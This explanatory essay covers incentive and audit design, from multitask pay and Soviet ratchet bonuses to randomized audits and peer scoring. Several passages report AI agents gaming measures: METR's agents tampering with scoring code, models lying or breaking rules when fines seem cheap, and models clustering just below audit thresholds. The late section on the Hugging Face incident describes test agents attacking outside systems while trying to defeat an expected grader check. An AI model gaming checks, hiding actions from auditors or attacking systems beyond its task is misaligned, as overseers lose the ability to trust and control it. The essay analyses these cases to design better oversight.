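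Over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and the overseer stepped in at 99.8%. At safe points, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%, although in one run the agent asked 19% of the time. This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate without a central controller. It is weaker evidence about human oversight, because people get tired, overlook things and don't learn from the same reward signal. Both models also had the same objective, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent with a different objective would ask.

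### Checking the rewards in practice

A centre can test a difference reward by switching off a few randomly chosen nodes for short periods and comparing the change in the central objective with the rewards those nodes have been receiving. If a node receives large rewards but its absence makes no difference, it may be getting credit for other nodes' work. It may also be a useful backup, so the centre should repeat the test when the other nodes are busy or out of action.

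When results are poor but stable, the nodes may be stuck in a bad equilibrium or following bad incentives. To find out which, the centre can ask several nodes to change together for a trial period. If the objective improves and the nodes keep to the new arrangement afterwards, the rewards were probably sound and the nodes only needed help to coordinate. If the objective improves but the nodes go back to their old choices, their private interests still outweigh the rewards.

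Large, regular swings usually mean that too many nodes are responding to the same price at the same time. The centre should slow or stagger their responses. Raising the price will not help, because it only changes where the nodes rush next.

A centre that rewards nodes for agreeing has to check a sample of cases itself, as a monitor overseeing several actors does, because the nodes can agree closely and still be wrong. If their errors all lie on one side of the correct action, the nodes share a bias that coupled rewards cannot remove.

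## Choosing measures and revising targets

Most of the rewards in the last section require the centre to measure its objective. Usually it has to reward something it can count instead, such as units produced or patients seen on time. A scheme can then be incentive compatible for the measure and still harm the central objective, because nodes gain by neglecting whatever the measure leaves out. A difference reward has the same weakness if the centre calculates it from an incomplete measure.

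### Several tasks and one measure

Suppose a node has ten hours to divide between making parts and maintaining its machine. The centre can count the parts but can't see the maintenance. The value to the centre is hours of production multiplied by hours of maintenance, since parts from a neglected machine are useless, as is a well-maintained machine that makes nothing. An equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the centre pays for each part, the node spends all ten hours on production, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0.

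A smaller payment per part would not help, because even a cent makes production pay better than maintenance. With a fixed wage, the node has no reason to favour either task. If it is willing to work ten hours for that wage, the centre can ask it to split the hours equally between the two and get 25.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) give the general model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A node divides its effort among several tasks, and how much it minds the work depends on its total effort. Up to a point it doesn't mind working, so it does some work even for a fixed wage. The centre pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing unless some unmeasured task is also done, the best rate for the measured task is zero. They had in mind the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that such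 pay would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing.

Most unmeasured tasks are useful without being essential, and then a weak reward may be best. If the centre can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, their formula for the best rate reduces to this:

best reward for an hour of measured work = value of that hour − (value of an hour of unmeasured work × hours of unmeasured work displaced)

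Suppose an hour of production is worth 10 to the centre and an hour of maintenance is worth 12, and each extra hour of production displaces half an hour of maintenance. The best reward is 10 − 6 = 4 per hour of production, or less if the measure is noisy and the node dislikes risk. If maintenance were worth 20 an hour, the best reward would be zero. But if production made maintenance easier, so that the node did more of both, the best reward would be more than 10.

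The evidence Holmström and Milgrom cite is indirect. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model, because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value and a salaried manager does not. But it doesn't show that the companies would have lost money by paying their managers bonuses.

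### The ratchet effect

A centre can also weaken a good measure by using the results to set the next target. If a good year leads to a harder target, a node that does its best now will earn less for the same work later, so it holds back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. About half of their pay depended on how their sales compared with a monthly goal. In part of the company, analysts calculated the goal for each product by a published formula:

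goal = 25% of last month's sales + 15% of sales two months ago + 10% of sales three months ago + 50% of sales in the same month last year

These percentages add up to 100%. If a salesperson sells an extra 100 crates this month, the goals for the next three months rise by 25, 15 and 10 crates, and the goal a year from now rises by 50. If pay simply rose and fell with the gap between sales and goal, the salesperson would lose the whole reward for those crates within a year.

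Elsewhere in the company, supervisors set the goals until August 2016, and some raised them much more than others after good results. When the company introduced the formula there too, some salespeople faced less ratcheting than before and others more. By comparing the two groups, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, raised sales by 19%. Going from no ratcheting to some did about twice as much damage as going from an average level to a high one. They estimate that ending ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but treat this as an upper bound because no company can credibly promise to ignore past results forever.

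The company reorganised its sales teams at the same time, which could also have affected sales. Bojilov and colleagues try to rule this out with survey data and a comparison with teams that already used the formula. The effect may be smaller at other firms, because CCU's salespeople had few similar employers to move to. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which labour-market competition almost eliminated a substantial ratchet effect.

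### Soviet bonuses

Soviet factory managers had reason to understate how much their factories could produce, because admitting it brought a harder target that year. They also had reason not to beat the target, because doing so brought a harder one the next year. In 1971 the government began to introduce a bonus scheme that dealt with the first problem. Weitzman analysed how it worked in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

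The planners first set a tentative target ȳ and a bonus B̄ for meeting it. The factory then chose its own target ŷ, which changed the planned bonus to

B̂ = B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ)

Once the factory had produced an amount y, it received

B̂ + α(y − ŷ) if y was at least ŷ

B̂ − γ(ŷ − y) if y was below ŷ

The factory earned β for each unit it promised and α for each extra unit, and lost γ for each promised unit it failed to deliver. The scheme works if α < β < γ.

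For example, let the tentative target be 100 units and the bonus for it 1,000 roubles, with α = 6, β = 10 and γ = 14. If the factory knows that it will produce 120 units, it earns most by promising exactly that:

| Target the factory chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment for producing 120 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +120 | 1,120 |
| 110 | 1,100 | +60 | 1,160 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
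| 130 | 1,300 | −140 | 1,160 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −280 | 1,120 |

A factory that is unsure of its output has to weigh two risks. If it promises one more unit and produces enough, it gains β − α. If it falls short, it loses γ − β. It does best to raise its target until these balance, which happens when

probability of meeting the target = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the numbers above, this is 4/8, so the factory promises an amount it expects to reach half the time. If the planners raised γ to 26, the factory would choose a target it expected to reach 80% of the time. The planners can therefore set how cautious the forecasts will be. A factory that dislikes risk will promise less than the formula implies.

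All this assumes that the factory's manager cares only about the current year. Suppose the planners make each year's output the next year's tentative target and leave the bonus for meeting it at 1,000 roubles. The factory can easily make 100 units, and the effort of making 20 more costs the manager the equivalent of 60 roubles a year. If he makes 120 units in the first year, the factory earns an extra 200 roubles, a net gain of 140. From the second year on, it has to make 120 units just to earn 1,000 roubles, so his extra effort no longer raises the bonus. By the fourth year, he is worse off overall than if he had never made more than 100.

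Weitzman acknowledges that the scheme does not remove this problem. The Soviet rules tried to reduce it by fixing each year's targets and coefficients at the start of a five-year plan. When Weitzman wrote, it was too early to say how the scheme worked in practice, but he had seen reports that some factories had trouble understanding it.

### Waiting times in the English health service

In 2001 the English health department began publishing yearly ratings of hospitals and other health organisations, based on about 50 measures. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the official results with evidence from inspections and surveys.

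The official results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people came. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had the ratings.

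Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

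Some hospitals met their targets by making care worse. They kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The hospital had moved effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as the node does when it stops maintaining its machine.

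Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real, but later research found that the four-hour target benefited patients. The target originally covered 98% of patients and later 95%, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated its effects from how patients' departures bunched around the four-hour mark. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%.

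Deaths are much harder to misreport than waiting times, so the fall in deaths is strong evidence of a real benefit. The reason for the fall is less clear, but the target probably worked because long waits are dangerous in an emergency. Mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, and not in those with the largest rise in admissions, though the researchers caution in an article for VoxEU, an economics website, that this comparison does not prove cause and effect. A centre should therefore compare the harm from gaming with the benefit from the work that a target encourages, rather than abandon the target merely because some nodes game it.

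### AI agents that raise their scores

AI agents also game measures. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent models had sometimes obtained high scores on programming and research tasks without doing the work. In one task, an agent had to make a calculation run faster. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and interfered with the program's timing. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the model answered no, so it probably had not simply misunderstood the task.

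These agents went further than the node in the ten-hour example, which neglects maintenance but does make the parts. A lower rate for parts would improve that node's choices. But an agent that can change its own score gains by doing so at almost any rate, so the centre has to protect the measure before adjusting the rate. METR found this behaviour far more often in tasks where the agent could see the scoring code. Hiding the code may therefore help, though an agent may still find faults in a hidden test by trial and error.

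### What each remedy costs

The ten-hour example shows that much depends on the exact form of the payment. In this table, the centre can also choose to measure maintenance.

| What the centre pays for | Hours of production and maintenance | Value to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance (a fixed wage) | 5 and 5, if the node does as asked | 25 |
| Production only | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| Both tasks, at the same hourly rate | Any split | 0 to 25 |
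| Both tasks, with slightly more for production | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| The task that gets fewer hours | 5 and 5 | 25 |

A weaker reward is easy to introduce and needs no new information, but a node that works only when rewarded will do little. If the node would work only four hours for a fixed wage, the centre would get 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 25, though it would still be better off than if it paid for production alone. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a centre that uses weak rewards can restrict what else people do with their time, which is why an office worker on a fixed wage may have less freedom to run personal errands than a salesperson on commission.

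Adding measures helps if they cover everything important and the rates are right. As the table shows, a small error in the rates can undo the benefit when the node can move its hours freely between tasks. Paying for the neglected task avoids this, but the centre then has to measure both tasks well. If it measures maintenance by the number of completed forms, the node will put its effort into completing forms rather than maintenance. Each new reward also draws effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. The English ratings used about 50 measures and still left out the follow-up appointments.

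Another option is to split the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that the centre should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that it can pay the first by results and the second a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated. One worker can maintain a machine that another uses, but a nurse has to show kindness while treating patients.

A centre can also conceal which measure it will use. Suppose it promises to pay for either production or maintenance and tosses a coin to decide which after the work is done. A node that dislikes risk splits its ten hours equally, because it then gets five hours' pay either way. But a node that cares only about its average pay has no reason to prefer an equal split, since every split earns it five hours' pay on average. Secrecy also leaves honest nodes unsure what the centre wants, and they may suspect it of choosing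 the measure that lets it pay least. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, whose locations drivers may know without knowing which ones are switched on.

Fixing targets for a set term reduces the ratchet effect. If the Soviet factory's tentative target stays at 100 for five years, its manager gains 140 roubles a year by making 120 units, or 700 over the term. But he still has a reason to hold back in the last year if the planners will base the next plan on that year's output. Holding back would lose him 140 roubles that year but avoid a higher tentative target, which would cost the factory 200 roubles a year for the next five years. The centre also has to keep to terms that turn out to be too generous, because correcting them before the term ends would bring the ratchet back. If a new machine raises output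 to 150 with no extra effort, for example, the factory collects an extra 500 roubles a year until the term ends.

The centre can weaken the link between a node's results and its later targets by basing those targets on other nodes' results. IESE Insight, a business school publication, reports that shrewd managers base new targets on results across the company and do not raise them because of one person's extraordinary effort. This approach works only if the nodes face similar conditions, and it gives colleagues a reason to discourage anyone whose results would raise everyone's target.

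### Signs of gaming in the data

Results that cluster just inside a limit are a warning sign, but they can come from either altered records or real improvement. The ambulance records had a spike at eight minutes because staff had changed the times. Emergency patients tended to leave just before four hours, and at least some of them did receive faster care. To tell the two causes apart, the centre needs evidence that the nodes don't produce, such as patient surveys, deaths or unannounced audits of the original records. If the official figures improve and the independent ones do not, the records are probably wrong.

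Other patterns show up outside the measured results. If a hospital meets its target for first appointments while follow-ups get later, it has probably moved effort from follow-ups to first appointments. If results are good only in weeks when the centre measures them, managers may be bringing in extra staff or postponing other work, as English hospitals did. If the share of calls classed as urgent changes sharply after a target for urgent calls begins, the centre should check whether staff are classifying the same calls differently.

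Nodes that fear a ratchet tend to beat their targets only slightly. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise Soviet director would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%. At CCU, daily sales fell as salespeople approached and passed their monthly goal. Compared with days when they had reached less than 80% of the goal, sales were 8% lower once they had reached 80% to 90%, 18% lower just after they had met it and 27% lower once they had passed 120%. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as salespeople deliberately holding back. But customers who had already stocked up may also have needed less, and the commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal, so the largest falls are the weakest evidence of a ratchet.

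A target that rises after a good year does not prove that nodes are holding back, since the centre may have learned that conditions have permanently improved. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on surveys from 2011 to 2019, shows that some earlier tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed. It proposes asking whether managers find their targets harder to reach after they have performed well. If they do, the centre is punishing good results, even if each target looks reasonable by itself.

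## Setting audits and penalties

The centre can use independent evidence to detect that nodes are falsifying their results, but the nodes will continue unless they expect to be worse off for it. The centre can check them often or punish them heavily. Checks take time and money, while threatening a penalty takes almost none of either, so heavy penalties seem cheaper.

### How often to check

The economic theory of enforcement starts from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. It treats breaking a rule as a calculation, in which a node stays honest if

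chance of an audit × penalty ≥ gain from the violation

Suppose a supplier can save 10 by skipping a safety test, and the penalty for skipping it is 200. If an audit always reveals a skipped test, the centre needs to audit only 5% of suppliers, because 0.05 × 200 = 10. With a penalty of 20 it would have to audit 50%, and with a penalty of 2,000 only 0.5%.

The centre seldom knows the gain exactly, and it varies between nodes. Deterring a supplier that saves 15 by skipping the test requires an audit rate of 7.5%, so a rate set for the average supplier does not deter those that save the most.

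### Why checks should come as a surprise

The calculation assumes that nodes don't know whether the centre will check them. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that without this uncertainty, an owner can't get more work done by hiring more people. Suppose she can watch one worker at a time for 40 hours a week. If workers always know when she is watching, they work only then, so she gets 40 hours of work a week whether she employs ten people or a hundred. Hiring supervisors doesn't help, because they supervise only while she is watching them.

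If workers can't tell when someone is watching, the threat of losing pay affects them all the time. One supervisor can then keep several people working, and the owner can keep the supervisors working in the same way. As Mookherjee explains, the firm can then grow without limit by adding layers of supervisors, provided that the owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing the production work herself. The model assumes that supervisors report honestly, so it doesn't cover workers bribing supervisors.

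With AI agents, the centre may be able to hide whether a task is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a centre that mixes tests with real work. An agent whose aims differ from the centre's may then behave well on a real task in case it is a test, or misbehave during a test and so reveal itself.

The centre should not let the agents choose which cases to audit. In one task from *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), each agent handles one customer request and can't see what the others decide. Together, the agents must send about 1% of all requests to human review at random. As the title indicates, agents choose less randomly as a group when their inputs are shared or follow a pattern. Drawing the sample with a random number generator that the agents can't see is safer.

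### What concealment changes

Audits work less well if agents can hide what they have done. Gans and Holden study this problem in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (October 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, an agent chooses between a permitted and a forbidden action and decides how much effort to put into hiding the forbidden one.

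Suppose the supplier can forge a test certificate at a cost of 2, and auditors detect only one forgery in five. Skipping the test now gains the supplier 8 after the cost of the forgery, and the average penalty per audit falls from 200 to 40. The centre therefore has to audit 20% of suppliers. The table also shows the case where auditors cannot detect a forgery.

| How the supplier hides the violation | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit finds it | Audit rate needed with a penalty of 200 |
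|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| A forgery that sometimes fails | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| A perfect forgery | 2 | 0% | No rate is enough |
| A perfect but expensive forgery | 12 | 0% | None, since it costs more than it gains |

In general, the audit rate must be at least

(gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit finds the violation × penalty)

for every method of hiding that the node could use. A larger penalty can compensate for a small chance of detection, and with a penalty of 800 the centre could go back to auditing 5%. It can't compensate for a chance of zero. If nodes can erase the evidence for less than they gain, the centre has to keep better evidence, make hiding more expensive or reduce the gain itself.

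More audits also lead the remaining violators to hide more. Suppose 1,000 suppliers face the choice in the first two rows, and the centre audits 1% of them. Skipping the test openly is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average, while skipping it and forging the certificate is worth 8 − 0.4 = 7.6. No supplier forges, so the ten audits catch ten violators. If the centre raises the rate to 4%, skipping the test openly is worth 2 and skipping it with a forged certificate is worth 6.4. All the suppliers now forge their certificates, and the 40 audits catch eight of them.

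The centre has quadrupled its audits but caught fewer suppliers and deterred none. An audit rate of 20% would have deterred them all. A partial increase can therefore be worse than none, especially since concealment can itself do harm, such as when other customers rely on the forged certificates. Gans and Holden prove that those who keep violating can do more harm to third parties as the audit rate rises.

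### When nodes can learn the draw

Rare, severe audits also work poorly if suppliers can find out in advance who will be audited. Suppose a supplier can pay 1 to learn whether it is on this month's audit list, and skips the test only if it isn't. At an audit rate of 5%, it gains 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the supplier never incurs it. The centre would have to audit 90% of suppliers to make this unprofitable.

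When audits are rare, a node that sees the audit list in advance nearly always finds that it can cheat safely. Seeing the list is therefore most valuable under the schemes that Becker's condition favours. The simplest remedy is to draw the list after the nodes have acted, though the evidence then has to last until the audit.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

Sometimes an agent can't succeed by honest means. Suppose it earns 10 for solving a task and nothing for giving up, and the task has no permitted solution. If the only penalty for cheating is forfeiting the 10, the agent has nothing to lose by trying. Even if the centre catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 1 on average, while giving up earns nothing.

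Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. If the agent earned 4 for stopping and reporting that it couldn't solve the task, any chance of detection above 60% would be enough to deter cheating. If the centre could also impose a penalty of 200, it would need to audit only 3% of attempts, because undetected cheating would earn the agent just 6 more than stopping.

The credit for stopping must be smaller than what an agent earns from honest success, net of effort, or agents will give up on tasks they could have solved. The centre must also be able to see that an agent has really stopped.

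### What limits penalties for people and firms

A centre can't fine a supplier more than the supplier owns. If the penalty in the first example is 200 but each supplier has only 50, the centre has to audit 20% of suppliers instead of 5%.

For employees, the worst penalty is often the loss of their pay, and the less often a firm checks, the more pay they must have to lose. Mookherjee describes a 1994 model by Qian that makes this exact. Suppose a day's work costs a worker the equivalent of 50 in effort, and the firm withholds the day's wage if it finds him idle. He works only if

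chance of a check × wage ≥ 50

If the firm checks a worker every other day on average, it has to pay him 100 a day. If it checks him one day in ten, it has to pay 500, so the money it saves on supervisors goes into wages.

Honest suppliers also need protection from mistaken penalties. Suppose audits condemn every supplier that skipped the test and half of those that did it. Cheating then raises a supplier's chance of a penalty when audited by only 50 percentage points, so the centre has to audit 10% of suppliers instead of 5%. If the draw is yearly, an honest supplier loses an average of 10 a year. It will leave unless the business is worth more than that to it, and a risk-averse supplier will leave sooner. Raising the penalty and auditing less often would make the losses rarer but larger, which is worse for a risk-averse supplier.

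False alarms also use up auditors' time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, warn that a regulator who invests only partly in AI monitoring may get congestion instead of deterrence. Suppose software screens 10,000 firms, of which 100 are cheating. It flags 90 of the cheats and 5% of the honest firms, 585 in total, but staff have time to review only 100. On average, those 100 include 15 cheats. That number would rise to 17 if the software flagged every cheat, or to 27 if it instead raised half as many false alarms.

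In Jin and colleagues' model, a firm caught breaking a rule can redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are capped, the firm does one of three things: it complies from the start, breaks the rules until it is first caught, or keeps redesigning. Better monitoring can move the firm from repeated redesign to stopping when first caught, but the firm can also use AI to redesign more cheaply.

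A centre that worries about false accusations may forgive a small number of complaints, but it must then choose how to penalise any above that number. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compares rules for AI sellers whose customers sometimes complain without cause. One rule lowers a seller's reputation a little for each complaint above the tolerated level, and another punishes only when complaints cross an alarm threshold. A language model told to exploit the tolerance did roughly half as much harm to consumers under the gradual rule, because the threshold rule let it keep selling between alarms.

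The model did this badly and lied far more than the tolerance allowed. A perfectly calculating liar would do much less harm, 0.023 on the same scale, but the harm rises to 0.125 when false complaints become four times as common. A fair tolerance has to allow more dishonesty when the evidence is noisier.

### Do penalties work on AI agents?

An AI agent can't run out of money or resign, and its developer writes its training objective, so the developer can attach a penalty of any size to a violation. The developer can also train the agent to dislike uncertain scores. Suppose cheating scores 10 under one evaluator and 0 under another that would expose it, while honest work scores 4 under both. If the agent is equally likely to face either evaluator and doesn't know which, cheating has the higher average score, but an agent that dislikes risk enough will choose honest work. This stops working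 if the agent can hide the cheating so well that it scores above 4 even under the stricter evaluator, after subtracting any score it gives up to hide it.

Gans and Holden caution that an agent may lose nothing by using the developer's computers to hide its actions, and that a penalty that exists only as a number in the rules need not change which action the agent prefers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also expresses scepticism about treating language models like the agents in economic models, and cites work that challenges the idea that language models have stable and steerable preferences.

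*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides evidence for this doubt. It gave twelve language models the job of choosing a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated only the requirement, ten models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five always complied, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 31B only 48%.

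A small chance of a $2,400 fine costs less on average than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, so Becker's condition predicts that a calculating agent will break it. It predicts the same when nobody mentions a fine, but in that case the models followed the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycares, in which parents came late more often after the daycares introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. A centre that relies on an agent's respect for rules may therefore do better not to mention a weak penalty in its instructions. The experiment tested only one kind of purchase, and no model paid a fine.

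Punishment also failed to help in a simulated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting people pay to punish one another raises their contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. Among language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some of the agents punished the most generous players, which may partly explain the drop.

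Penalties can have more effect when they are part of training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models of one to two billion parameters to score well with an automatic judge that could be fooled. In a random share of cases, a more reliable judge replaced the score with its own and subtracted a fine if the first judge had heavily overrated the answer. The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine together to keep the expected fine constant.

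By Becker's condition, all these combinations should deter equally well. But raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the trained models' win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits hardly improved on no audits. One likely reason is that models learn from the cases in their training, which seldom include a rare fine. But each audit also replaced a bad score with a better one, so frequent audits would have improved the training even without fines. The experiment is therefore better evidence for frequent checks than against Becker's theory.

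Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers that looked suspicious. Targeted audits were no more efficient per audit than random ones, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. They call this clustering a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can predict.

### Auditors have incentives too

In the cases above, the centre sets an audit rate and keeps to it. If it instead lets an auditor decide how often to check, and that auditor gains from catching violations but must spend resources on checking, a larger penalty can undermine its own deterrent effect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where one AI model solves problems and another checks the answers.

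Suppose a violation gains the solver 10 and the penalty is 200, while the auditor gains 20 for each violation it catches and loses 1 for each check. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 5% of answers, which leaves the solver indifferent between honesty and cheating. The solver cheats 5% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent too, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the centre doubles the penalty to 400, the auditor checks only 2.5% of answers, and the solver still cheats 5% of the time. To reduce cheating to 1%, the centre has to raise the auditor's reward for a catch to 100.

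This balance is also unstable, because the auditor checks less when cheating becomes rare, and cheating then returns. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues therefore let a program keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. In a test with a language model that writes code, this reduced confident but wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. A centre that can commit to a fixed audit rate avoids the problem more simply, but it has to keep running audits that find almost nothing.

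### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to obtain secret strings of text by exploiting particular weaknesses. Many already had the strings by forbidden means but expected the grader to check their methods, and went on to attack other systems while looking for ways to defeat that check. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the grader made no such check and that the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores.

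Gans and Holden explain the agents' behaviour by the incentives they believed they had. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and most of the tasks they discussed were among these 198. Giving up earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only take away the credit for the task. A forbidden attempt was therefore never worse than stopping. Agents that thought the grader had already disqualified them had no credit left to lose.

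The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. They would have gained much less by studying it if the developer had chosen the check at random after they finished. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter their records, so the developer did not need better evidence. Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the size of the penalty and when the check was chosen, both of which the developer controlled.

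The diagnosis fits the facts, but it rests on a single case examined after the event, and nobody knows whether a larger penalty would have changed what these agents did. ITWeb reports that some of them acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while a few refused. Since they faced much the same rewards, something else must explain the difference.

The centre also wants to learn of breaches quickly. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they fear that a report will automatically bring punishment. A lower fine for confessing can encourage reporting, but it can also leave the breach profitable. Suppose the centre audits 5% of suppliers, and the supplier that can forge a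 certificate has skipped the test. Hiding this costs the supplier 2 for the forgery and another 2 in expected penalties, so it will confess only if the fine for confessing is below 4. With a fine that low, skipping the test and confessing is still worth more than 6 to the supplier.

Gans and Holden suggest a separate, heavier penalty for carrying on after a breach. This can make confession the better choice without weakening the deterrent against the original violation, but only if the node must give up enough to carry on without leaving evidence and the centre can set the penalty as high as needed.

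### What a falling catch rate means

Audits can find fewer violations even when the nodes have not become more honest. In the example of the 1,000 suppliers, the share of audits that found a violation fell from 100% to 20% while every supplier went on cheating. The centre would have seen the same figures, eight violations in 40 audits, if 800 suppliers had become honest and the other 200 had cheated openly.

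To tell these apart, the centre can plant some violations, hidden as well as a node could hide them, and count how many the auditors find. If they find only a fifth of the planted violations, eight catches in 40 audits suggest that nearly every supplier is cheating. If they find all of them, about a fifth of suppliers are cheating. The planted violations have to use the same methods as nodes do, so the centre should also examine a few randomly chosen nodes much more thoroughly than usual to learn those methods. The centre can also track harm that nodes can't hide. If audits find fewer skipped tests but parts keep failing in use, the suppliers have probably become better at forging certificates.

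## Using reports from the nodes alongside central audits

An auditor sees a node for a day or two, while its neighbours, customers and workers may watch it all year. These people often know who is cheating, but only the centre can fine or dismiss anyone, and it doesn't know which nodes to investigate.

In theory, reports from the nodes can make central audits much more effective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suppliers skip a safety test, and the centre can carry out only 50 audits. If it picks suppliers at random, it catches five cheats on average. Now suppose customers complain about 80 of the cheats and, by mistake, about 45 of the honest suppliers. If the centre picks at random from these 125 suppliers instead, it catches 32 cheats on average. A cheat's chance of being audited rises from 5% to 32%, and an honest supplier's falls from 5% to 2%.

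All this depends on customers complaining and telling the truth. A cheat who can bribe or frighten his customers would escape detection, so the centre should assign some audits at random. It also needs a way to encourage honest reports, even when it can't verify them.

### Scoring reports against each other

*Peer scoring* pays a node according to how well its report predicts other nodes' reports. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, which we can picture as deciding whether to go ahead with a job. Half the time, the job is worth doing and both agents get a high signal. Otherwise, one agent gets a high signal and the other a low one, and each agent is equally likely to get the low one. The human wants both agents to go ahead if both signals are high, and neither to go ahead otherwise. But each agent always prefers to go ahead, so an agent with a low signal has an incentive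 to report a high one.

The human can't see the signals but knows how they go together. An agent with a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's signal is high too. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. The human can therefore treat each agent's report as a forecast of the other's report and score the forecast:

score = 2 × (probability the forecast gave to what the other reported) − (sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities)

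A report of "high" stands for a forecast of 2/3 and 1/3, and the squares of these add up to 5/9. If the other agent also reports "high", the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9. The remaining scores follow in the same way:

| Agent's own report | Score if the other reports "high" | Score if the other reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is honest. An agent with a high signal then expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it tells the truth, and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if it lies. An agent with a low signal expects 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it lies. With either signal, lying lowers the agent's expected payoff by 2/9.

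That loss has to outweigh whatever the agent gains elsewhere by lying. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to an agent. If its signal is low, it gains 1 by claiming a high one, because both agents would then go ahead. The human must multiply the scores by more than 4.5 to make this lie unprofitable. This may cost an AI developer nothing, but a centre that pays people has to fund the larger payments.

The human must also know exactly what each signal leads an agent to believe about the other agent's signal, and different signals must lead to different beliefs. If the two agents' signals were independent, reports of "high" and "low" would imply the same forecast, and an agent would lose nothing by lying.

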